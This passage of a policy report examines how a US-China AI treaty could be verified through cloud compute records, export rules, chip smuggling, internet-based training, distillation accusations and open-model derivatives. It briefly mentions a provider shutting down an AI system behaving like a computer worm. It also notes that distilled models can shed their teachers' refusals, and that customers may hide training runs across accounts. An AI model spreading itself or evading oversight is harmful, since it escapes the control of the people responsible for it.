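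Developers differ in how much computing power they rent. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres owned by other companies. DeepSeek trained in China on Nvidia chips it had stockpiled before the export bans, according to the same report as relayed by IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia* (2025). So a rule about foreign data centres would hurt Alibaba much more than DeepSeek.

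Moonshot's source of chips is less clear. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November 2026 that Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Ant Group had all built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American companies may not sell to China. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports the claim, which is based only on DePue's own research, described in a social media post. Even if he is right, the companies could have rented the chips abroad, which many lawyers thought was legal at the time.

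A small developer may not need many chips. Prime Intellect used 512 Nvidia H200s for about two months to turn Z.ai's base model into INTELLECT-3. Like most start-ups, it rented its chips, so the provider's records would show when it started and how many it used.

### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed proposal for using those records. It compares cloud providers with banks, which must check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments, and with airlines, which must refuse to carry certain passengers. It proposes that providers protect model weights from theft, record how much computing power each customer uses, check that customers' reports are true, and cut off customers who break the rules.

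Providers already collect most of the data they need for this, because they bill by the chip and the hour. Training also looks different from everyday use. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy day and night for weeks, and the chips constantly exchange updates. When people use a finished model, demand varies with the time of day, and small groups of chips can answer separate requests with little communication between them.

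If DeepSeek had rented the 2,048 H800s on which it trained V3, the provider would have seen one customer running all of them for about 54 days. Even at full 8-bit speed throughout, the chips could not have performed more than 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The provider could therefore have ruled out a breach of a 10^26 FLOP limit without reading DeepSeek's code.

A cloud provider could not tell a government what a customer's model was for. Heim and colleagues say providers cannot at present check what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without looking at the customer's code and data. They hope that "confidential computing", in which the hardware certifies what ran on it, will eventually let customers prove these facts without revealing their secrets. Until then, a provider could help enforce a training ceiling or a pause, but could do little to enforce a promise to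 test models before release.

A customer could also try to hide a training run by splitting it between several accounts or making it look like ordinary use. Heim and colleagues consider this problem unsolved. They also warn that customers will move to countries with looser rules unless many governments adopt the scheme together.

### Customer checks in American and Chinese law

No American law requires cloud companies to tell the government about large training runs by American customers. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed a know-your-customer rule that would have required providers to identify their foreign customers and report those that trained very capable models. ChinaTalk was still calling for the rule to be put into effect in April 2026, and the Commerce Department does not seem to have finalised it since. California's failed SB 1047 would have required operators of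 large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a powerful model, but SB 53 does not include this requirement.

A start-up in Austin can rent 30,000 chips from Oracle, and the US government will learn about it only if one of them chooses to disclose it. If the United States promised that none of its developers would train models above a certain compute limit, it would be relying on those developers to count their own FLOP.

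The US government requires more customer screening from Chinese data centres that buy advanced American chips than from data centres in the United States. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) sets conditions for selling chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 to China, including that the Chinese buyer rigorously screen its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users.

China seems to have no rule that makes cloud providers report large training runs either. Its 2017 Cybersecurity Law requires people to register for many internet services under their real names, and Alibaba Cloud checks the identity of its customers in mainland China. Beijing could therefore find out fairly easily who rents the chips, but it would still have to instruct the cloud companies to add up each customer's use of them.

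### The November 2026 rule on remote access

On 16 November 2026 BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, released a rule on renting chips to Chinese companies through third countries. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes that statement as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about whether to issue it.

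Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows the data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

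A chip's processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its processing performance is 15,832. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that it takes 758 H100s, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s, to exceed the limit. TechCrunch's figure of about 750 H100s, which The Vanguard USA (2026) repeats, comes from the same calculation.

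The limit applies to all of a data centre's restricted customers together, so three Chinese companies with 300 H100s each would exceed it. It also covers linked data centres that share their work, and customers that train models on a restricted company's behalf, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

A chip supplier such as Nvidia has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If the data centre won't say, the law presumes that the supplier knew about any forbidden use. This goes further than an ordinary know-your-customer rule, because the supplier must also check its customer's customers.

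Some Chinese companies have worked hard to avoid such questions. In March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 60 hard drives of training data in their suitcases, to use on about 300 rented servers. Their employer had previously rented through a Singaporean subsidiary, but set up a Malaysian one when the data centre suggested that this might attract less attention, according to Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips*. At eight chips per server, 300 servers hold 2,400 chips, about three times the new limit. The Malaysian subsidiary would not help now, because the rule depends on where the parent company is based.

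Data centres that already serve restricted companies above the limit must get a licence within 90 days, or by about 17 February 2027. American companies' data centres abroad are not exempt, according to WilmerHale. Oracle is likely to be an early test because it runs a cluster with ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, which ChinaTalk describes as the largest single uncertainty in its estimate. BIS will decide licences case by case, and a generous policy could let Chinese companies keep much of the computing capacity they now rent.

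Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the use, unless the recipient or its parent company is American. Suppliers that ship under this exception must send BIS monthly reports naming the buyer, its parent, the product and the quantity, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Those reports would help anyone trying to count the world's chips for a treaty.

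One exemption will be difficult to police. A data centre may serve restricted companies without a licence if the supplier tells BIS and the companies use the chips only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that picks the next video on TikTok. But many of these systems now run on large transformer models, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes, so training one may look much like training a chatbot. The data centre would have to trust ByteDance's description of what it is training or inspect its code.

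BIS's legal authority is uncertain too, because it used to treat cloud computing as outside the export rules. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access but has not become law. BIS now maintains that some of this renting has been illegal since 2023. That surprised many of the companies doing it, and a court might well disagree with BIS.

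The rule may not survive, and BIS did not write it to restrain AI. It applies to a Chinese company forecasting the weather on 1,000 H100s in Johor, but not to an American start-up training an agent to hack banks in the same data centre. National Law Review points out that it also does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips inside the United States, because those chips were never exported. Washington and Beijing could use the rule's customer checks in a treaty, but they would have to apply them to developers of every nationality and to data centres in their own countries.

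### What 750 chips can train

Even a treaty version would need a limit on unreported computing power, and the American limit is low enough to be a useful example. The table is based on 750 H100s running at an assumed 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, or about 3 × 10^17 operations a second.

| Training computation | Example | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^19 FLOP | Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens | About 2 minutes |
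| 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | DeepSeek-V3 | About 4 months |
| 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP | GLM-5 | About 9 months |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | The largest Chinese runs known in October 2026 | Just over 2 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's threshold and Beijing's draft threshold | Nearly 11 years |

Training V3 on 750 chips would take nearly five months, based on the chip-hours DeepSeek reported, so the estimate is about right. The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 would add about eight days.

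So the rule is a serious obstacle to training a model at the 10^26 threshold on rented chips. To finish in a year, a Chinese developer would need about 8,000 H100s, more than ten times the limit. It could not easily spread them over a dozen data centres, because centres working together on one run would probably count as linked. But it could train a model of DeepSeek-V3's size without a licence, as long as the data centre had no other large Chinese customers.

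BIS set the limit in processing performance rather than number of chips, so faster chips don't loosen it, but better training methods do. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, as MIRI assumes in its draft, then two years from now the same chips could train a model to match V3 in about two weeks. BIS would have to keep lowering the limit for it to stay equally strict, and would soon be asking questions about customers with a few dozen chips.

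### Smuggled and Chinese-made chips

A cloud provider can only report on chips that it owns. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. This estimate is higher than ChinaTalk's, though the ranges overlap. Customs records are further evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

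The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. According to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026), investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

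A stock of 660,000 chips would be enough for more than 20 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP, but the chips are probably scattered among many buyers, and Nvidia will not service them. Anyone who gathered 29,000 H100s for one run would also need roughly 40 megawatts of electricity, which is hard to hide from the power company.

Chip smuggling is a bigger problem for Washington's export controls than for a treaty that Beijing wanted to keep. Smugglers hide the chips from American officials, and the chips end up in Chinese buildings on the Chinese power grid, where Beijing's inspectors could count them. But Beijing would then have to show Washington a list of chips China was never supposed to have. It might prefer to omit the smuggled chips, and American officials would have no sales records to challenge the list with.

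Chinese-made chips shift control in a similar way. Epoch AI reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new computing power in China, at least by advertised speed. Chinese regulators have also forbidden ByteDance to use Nvidia chips in new data centres, according to IBTimes UK, citing The Information. As Huawei chips replace Nvidia ones, American export rules matter less to China's developers, who become more dependent on a few Chinese manufacturers that Beijing can direct. Chip control could still support a mutual promise, but Washington would have to trust Beijing's figures or send inspectors.

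### Training over the internet

Developers might also train models without large data centres. Chips in ordinary training exchange so much information that they need very fast connections, so developers put them in the same building. Researchers have found ways to make these exchanges smaller and less frequent, so that volunteers can train one model together over ordinary internet connections.

The largest training run of this kind so far seems to be the one described in *Covenant-72B* (2026), which produced a 72-billion-parameter model. Anyone could join, whereas two earlier projects, INTELLECT-1 (10 billion parameters) and Psyche Consilience (40 billion), admitted only approved participants. The model did about as well on standard tests as models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres, including one of Meta's older Llama models. The comparison is loose because the models were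 trained on different data and different amounts of it.

INTELLECT-1 was trained on a trillion tokens. If Covenant-72B used about as many, its training took around 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is an eighth of what DeepSeek used to train V3 and less than 0.5% of 10^26 FLOP. It is also more than Tsinghua University and Z.ai used to train GLM-130B in 2022, so volunteers on the internet were perhaps four years behind a leading Chinese university.

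*Agora* (2026) describes a smaller project whose participants mostly used consumer gaming chips. Over 40 days, 330 contributors trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, using about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. At that pace, they would need 14 years to match V3's training compute and more than 400 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 in 40 days would take nearly 4,000 times as many contributors.

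This kind of training can already get around a very low compute threshold, but not yet a high one. MIRI's draft treaty would require approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP. *Agora*'s contributors passed that mark with chips that most of them could presumably have kept at home under the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

It also makes it less clear whom a government should hold responsible. *Agora* splits the model between participants so that no single one ever holds all the weights, and its designers want to make it impossible for anyone to extract them. That would prevent the usual kind of open release. But if the project went wrong, officials would have to pursue the people who coordinate the run, or hundreds of contributors in many countries who may be anonymous, rather than simply ordering a company to switch off a cluster.

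### Models that are already trained

Control over chips is weakest once somebody has published a model's weights. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 needs 671 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight H200s. Renting that server would cost $16 an hour at DeepSeek's figure of $2 per chip. If a cloud provider reported every customer of that size, its government would receive more reports than officials could handle.

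Providers could still help control large-scale use of a model. Thousands of agents need far more than one server, and Heim and colleagues give the example of a provider that shuts down an AI system behaving like a computer worm. The hyperscalers also run popular open-weight models on their own machines and sell access to them, so they could withdraw a dangerous one from most business customers in a day. They could not stop a hospital, a criminal or an army from running it on its own servers.

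### Owners that build models

Any scheme of this kind would rely on companies that have a stake in the outcome. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all build large models, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Google and SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok, both compete with Anthropic and rent chips to it. In China, Alibaba makes Qwen, runs one of the biggest clouds and bought a large stake in Moonshot in 2024.

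Under a mutual pause, Google would have a good reason to report a forbidden run by Anthropic, and Anthropic's other cloud providers might report it too. But Google uses its own chips, so nobody outside the company would see a forbidden run by Google. Heim and colleagues want the same rules to apply when a company supplies computing power to itself. That would close the gap in the law, but Google would still be reporting on itself.

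Cloud providers that compete with their customers might also misuse what they learn. A provider that counts a customer's training runs can estimate how large the customer's next model will be and when it will be ready. Amazon is one of Anthropic's main chip suppliers and also sells its own models. A finding by an Amazon researcher led to the June order against Anthropic. Nobody has shown that Amazon acted in bad faith, but a start-up with less money and political influence than Anthropic might hesitate to rent from a company that can report it.

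Governments accept similar conflicts of interest in banking, where they audit the banks and fine those that fail to report. They would need auditors for AI too, working inside the data centres, because outside estimates are too rough. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would use less than 2 per cent of the chips in the middle estimate, so it would not show up in Google's accounts or electricity bill. An inspector with access to the company's job schedules could find it in an afternoon.

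## Copying capability from stronger models

A developer can copy abilities from a stronger model by distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's answers. An inspector who counted every large training run could still miss a developer that does this. Companies not covered by a promise of restraint could use distillation to copy abilities from companies that are. But they need access to the stronger model, so they might also slow down when the leaders do.

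### Answers and probabilities

Suppose a start-up wants its model to get better at mathematics. It sends several thousand problems to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers, ideally with the working that led to them. It throws out answers it can show are wrong. Then it fine-tunes its own model, the student, to predict the saved text token by token. The working shows how to break a problem into steps and check for mistakes, so the student can learn some of the method as well as the answers.

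CNAS, a Washington think tank that wants strong countermeasures, reports in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that developers also use stronger models to write new training tasks, clean up data and grade the student model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

Computer scientists first used the word for something narrower. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token it knows. Asked for the capital of Australia, a teacher might give Canberra 90 per cent and Sydney 7 per cent, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. A paying customer sees only "Canberra", and can train the student to make that answer more likely. Someone who holds the teacher's weights can see every probability, and can train the student to reduce

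Σ p(w) × log[p(w) / q(w)]

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum covers all tokens. It reaches zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The student learns more from each token this way, including that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Paris.

Distillation in the strict sense trains a model on the full probabilities that a stronger "teacher" model assigns to each possible next token. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal enough for this, as Nathan Lambert, who worked on Ai2's Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He would use the term "synthetic data" for what Chinese companies take from Claude. Anyone with enough chips to run an open-weight teacher such as Kimi K3 can use its full probabilities.

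### What students learn

Early attempts to copy stronger models had discouraging results. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the fine-tuned models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and reasoning, the models had hardly improved, except at tasks that closely resembled their training examples. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but not most of its ability. Starting from a larger base model helped much more than training on more of ChatGPT's output.

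Two years later, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues got much better results with much less data. For their model s1, they chose 1,000 hard problems, collected worked solutions from one of Google's Gemini models and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about $14 at $2 per chip-hour. On 30 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school pupils, s1 got 17 right, compared with 8 for the original Qwen model. Two of the nine extra correct answers came from making the model reason for longer. Training on all 59,000 examples the team had collected did no better. The examples probably trained Qwen to use mathematics it had mostly learned already.

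In the best-known large experiment, reported in its R1 paper of January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller open models on 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning it generated with R1. The table gives the scores that Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) collected for the fine-tuned Qwen models, along with those of a comparison model from DeepSeek's paper that was trained with reinforcement learning alone. MATH is another set of competition problems, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

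| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |

The 32-billion-parameter student came close to its teacher and easily beat the model trained without a teacher. The smallest student lost most of the teacher's ability on the harder tests. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities, and warns that distilled models may do better on well-known benchmarks than on other tasks.

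*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the opposite in experiments on Qwen models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, where reinforcement learning improved mathematical reasoning more than distillation did. The two comparisons used different training data, and reinforcement learning methods had improved since DeepSeek's test. So a developer that loses access to its teacher model may have a better alternative now than in early 2025.

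### How much copying adds to a large model

These experiments mostly concern small student models, but large models like Kimi K3 would matter more to a treaty. Measuring the effect of copying on a large model would require training it twice, with and without the copied data. CNAS points out that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that outsiders have neither the Chinese companies' base models nor their data. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles, which might be a sign of copying, but might also mean that their developers put more effort into useful skills.

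Researchers have had to estimate how much distillation helps. Epoch AI thinks it could let a developer approach the leaders' broad abilities with several times less computation, but probably not ten times less. The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American companies have 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. According to ChinaTalk, the institute calculates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months.

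The two estimates agree fairly well. A 16-fold advantage in computation is four doublings. If each doubling is worth the same number of months, recovering half the advantage is like gaining two doublings, or four times as much computing power. But both estimates rely on the R1 experiments, so each only weakly supports the other.

Lambert thinks distillation matters less than this. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he says it is most useful when a developer moves into a new field and needs examples to start from. After that, the developer still has to generate and filter more data and do a lot of reinforcement learning. He thinks distillation contributes less to the finished model as developers expand that later work. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that distillation cannot fully explain Chinese progress, because Chinese researchers publish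 innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine.

### The accusations

American companies made their most detailed accusations in February 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, mostly about coding and using software tools. Moonshot had over 3.4 million, on topics including agents, coding and computer vision. DeepSeek had about 150,000, and in some of them it asked Claude to grade answers or to find politically safe replies to sensitive questions.

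Lambert estimates that the exchanges totalled 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model noticeably in the later stages of training. He calls DeepSeek's share negligible. By the same method, that share would be 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, not far below the roughly 4 billion that Epoch AI thinks are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model. DeepSeek could therefore have used those tokens to train a useful small model, even if they made no difference to its flagship model.

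In a memo to American lawmakers earlier that month, OpenAI had warned that DeepSeek was trying to replicate leading American companies' models and use them for its own training, according to Reuters' *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* (2026). Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning but did not name the company responsible, according to CNAS.

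The alleged copying then grew. Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba's Qwen team of extracting Claude's responses through 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September it attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, according to ChinaTalk. The total for five Chinese companies was more than 180 million in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

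### What Washington did about it

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, issued a memorandum that blamed "industrial-scale" copying mainly on groups in China. He accepted that distillation has legitimate uses, but wrote that there is "nothing open about supposedly open models" built by malicious extraction. The administration planned to share intelligence with American companies, help them develop joint defences and look for ways to act against those responsible, according to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish such campaigns.

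When Bessent threatened sanctions in July, he also mentioned the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign companies that American suppliers need a licence to serve. *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft* (Güldoğan, 2026) quotes him as saying that "open source is not open season on American IP". His threat covered only secret, large-scale copying that "cross[es] the line into IP theft", and it isn't clear where that line is. Using a model to build a competitor usually breaks the seller's terms of service, but American copyright law doesn't protect text that a machine wrote by itself.

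The State Department raised the issue with other governments, according to The Straits Times. In September the National Security Agency and other agencies issued a warning about distillation by Chinese companies, but sanctions were still only a threat in November. A negotiator could offer to drop that threat in return for a Chinese promise to stop the distillation, but China would first have to admit that it was happening.

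### Denials, and the state of the evidence

Beijing rejects the accusations. It has promised "countermeasures" if the United States uses them as a pretext to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). DeepSeek responded to an earlier version of the accusation in September 2025, when *Nature* published its R1 paper. The company said it had not deliberately trained its base model on other models' output, although its web data contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

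Kratsios made a more specific claim, that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Moonshot replied that the two releases were only 37 days apart, too little time to train a model of that quality, as the blogger ignacyr reports in *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*. Anthropic had also switched Fable 5 off for about half that time because of the Commerce Department's order. Lambert agrees that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. The timing doesn't rule out copying from earlier Claude models, which Anthropic alleged in February.

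No outside auditor seems to have examined the logs behind these claims. Anthropic says it matched accounts to companies through network addresses and other technical records, and that in some cases other firms saw the same activity. Those firms are mostly Anthropic's partners or competitors, and Anthropic was using the findings to argue for tighter chip controls. Microsoft's security researchers reported suspicious use of OpenAI's models by people allegedly linked to DeepSeek in 2024, according to Just Security, but Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest backer.

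Some evidence comes from outside the companies. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* finds that published Chinese papers, many by researchers with military or state ties, show a deliberate effort to copy American models' reasoning. This is little evidence about Moonshot or MiniMax. Chinese models sometimes call themselves Claude or ChatGPT, which Lambert attributes to training on those models' output, but a model could also learn to do this from ordinary web pages. At least some Chinese companies have therefore probably copied American models on a large scale, but nobody has publicly shown how much this contributed to any particular model.

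### Americans distil too

The practice is also common in the United States. Lichtenberg (2026) places Anthropic's complaint in a long argument over where standard industry practice becomes fraud. Anthropic itself agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

OpenAI sells tools that let customers distil its models. Ai2 used other models' output to train Olmo 3, and Lambert says some of the computing power for this came through the NAIRR pilot, so the American government helped pay for it. He remembers American academics worrying in 2022 and 2023 that training on ChatGPT's answers would break OpenAI's terms, but nobody took action against the smaller developers.

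Some American developers now train their models on answers from Chinese ones. Thinking Machines, a San Francisco start-up, used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its own model, Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. This was legal because Moonshot publishes its weights. A treaty that banned all distillation would stop Ai2 and Thinking Machines from using the technique, as well as MiniMax, and would make it harder for any company to produce a cheap version of its own model.

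### If the leaders stop

Copying, like fine-tuning, takes too little computation to reach a compute threshold. Training a 32-billion-parameter student once on 4 billion tokens takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of the amount at which MIRI's draft treaty starts to require approval. Training a model with as many active parameters as Qwen4-Max on 400 billion tokens would take about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a five-hundredth of California's threshold. The student's original training takes much more computation, but many developers start from a base model that someone else has published.

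Safety rules that bind only the teacher may not reach the student. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep its safeguards. A small experiment on political censorship suggests how this could happen. The San Francisco company CTGT trained a model for financial work on the answers of DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which denied that there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, the student said there was evidence. It had picked up the teacher's skills without its refusals. A refusal to help with cyberattacks could disappear in the same way.

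So the leaders would have to control access to the teacher models, and the effect would depend on what they stopped doing. If American companies stopped training new models but kept selling the current ones, a follower seven months behind would still have seven months of progress to learn from, and would run out of stronger models to copy only as it caught up. If the companies kept training but held each new model back for six months, followers would lose their newest teachers immediately. MiniMax seems to value new teachers highly, since Anthropic says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. ChinaTalk suggests that such delays might leave the balance between the two countries about where it was. But the companies would still be building more capable systems in private, which a promise not to train them is meant to prevent.

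### Followers that can teach themselves

A developer that does its own reinforcement learning depends less on copying a stronger model. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, draws on his experience at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils. In his account, copied answers mostly give a model a starting point, and the big gains come later, from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. At that stage, another model's answers are a poor substitute for those attempts.

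Before it made R1, DeepSeek had already shown that a model could improve without starting from worked examples. In an experiment called R1-Zero, it applied reinforcement learning directly to the base version of V3, and the model's AIME score rose from about 16 per cent to over 70 per cent. The base model may have learned from some of ChatGPT's answers on the web, but DeepSeek did not need continuing access to an American model to get that improvement.

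It did need chips. American companies now use more than half their computing power for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times, and Chinese companies have much less computing power. Without copying, they would also need more practice tasks and more human-written examples. Beren suspects that they copy models because hiring people is slow and expensive, and expects that China could quickly build an industry to supply this data. On the Institute for Progress's figures, losing access to American models would delay Chinese developers such as DeepSeek by about half a year.

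Weaker developers have fewer options, but they can learn from open models. CNAS notes that once one Chinese company has gained a capability, others can distil it from that company's models. Kimi K3 would stay online whatever Anthropic did. Lambert says that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that open models may be easier to learn from. A start-up could therefore keep improving its models for some time after the leaders stopped, though it would probably struggle to get far beyond the best open model.

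### Cutting followers off

Anthropic and OpenAI are already trying to stop unauthorised copying by hiding their models' full reasoning and looking for patterns that suggest distillation. Anthropic says early evidence shows a fall of 90 to 99 per cent in the data that copiers collect, though it expects them to find ways around the new measures. The measures may cost it 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) describes a general trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical defences alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to copy.

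If the defences work, they could help or harm a promise that binds only the leaders. Anthropic thinks tighter chip controls and an end to distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. On Amodei's reasoning, American companies could then slow down for longer without losing their lead. But Chinese companies that could no longer distil American models would have to invest in their own methods, and a later American slowdown would hold them back less.

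ByteDance has started to make that change by choice. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, because copying could narrow the gap but would rarely let ByteDance overtake the leaders. He admitted that this was making the company fall behind. ByteDance has enough other income to accept that for a while, and an American pause two years from now might not slow it at all.

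## Modified copies of released models

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up the defences that closed developers have against copying. Anyone can download the model, change it and upload the result under a new name. A promise of restraint would have to specify who is responsible for these derivatives, which far outnumber the models they come from.

### How people change a model

In ordinary fine-tuning, the computer adjusts every weight and stores several extra numbers for each one, which takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter in all. A model with 27 billion parameters, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, would need about 430 gigabytes, the memory of six H100 GPUs. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2021, can fine-tune the same model on one H100 because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to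 them.

A model keeps its weights in large tables called matrices. Suppose one of them, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. LoRA replaces it with

W + B × A

where B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying B by A gives a full-sized table of corrections, but the computer has to learn only the 131,072 numbers in B and A, less than 1 per cent of the number in W. The modifier chooses the 16, which is called the rank. A higher rank allows more complicated changes but takes more memory.

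Fine-tuning the 27-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, roughly the text of 80 novels, would take at most 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP. One H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed could do it in a little over an hour, for less than $3 at $2 per chip-hour. The modifier can then publish the correction alone as a small file for people who already have the base model. If a website later removed the base model, those people could keep using both.

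Some changes to a model need no training, so they would add nothing to the total counted towards a compute threshold. A person can merge two fine-tuned versions of the same model by averaging their weights on an ordinary computer. Quantisation rounds each weight to fewer digits so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. At four bits per weight, the 27-billion-parameter model shrinks to about 14 gigabytes and can run on a good gaming graphics card.

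### Counting the copies

At the start of December 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). An earlier Hugging Face report, which Constellation Research quotes, compared Qwen with other model families in the summer.

| Base models | Derivatives on Hugging Face, summer 2026 |
|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen | 151,448 |
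| Google's models | 82,506 |
| Meta's models | About 58,000 |
| Llama alone (part of Meta's total) | About 32,000 |

The Meta and Llama figures come from dividing the Qwen count by the ratios in Hugging Face's report. A comparable total for DeepSeek is harder to find. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, counted over 500 derivatives of R1 within about a week of its release in January 2025, and Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* puts DeepSeek among the five families that account for most fine-tuned models. DeepSeek made several of its small R1 models by fine-tuning Qwen, which complicates the count because copies of those models descend from both DeepSeek and Qwen.

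Alibaba claims over 300,000 derivatives of its Qwen models (Fortune, August 2026), about twice Hugging Face's figure at the time. Different definitions of a derivative may explain much of the gap. In March, Hugging Face found 113,000 models that used Qwen as their base but more than 200,000 repositories labelled with its name, according to Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas*. The 113,000 count depends largely on uploaders naming the base model, which someone with a reason to hide it can leave out. Neither figure includes copies on private servers.

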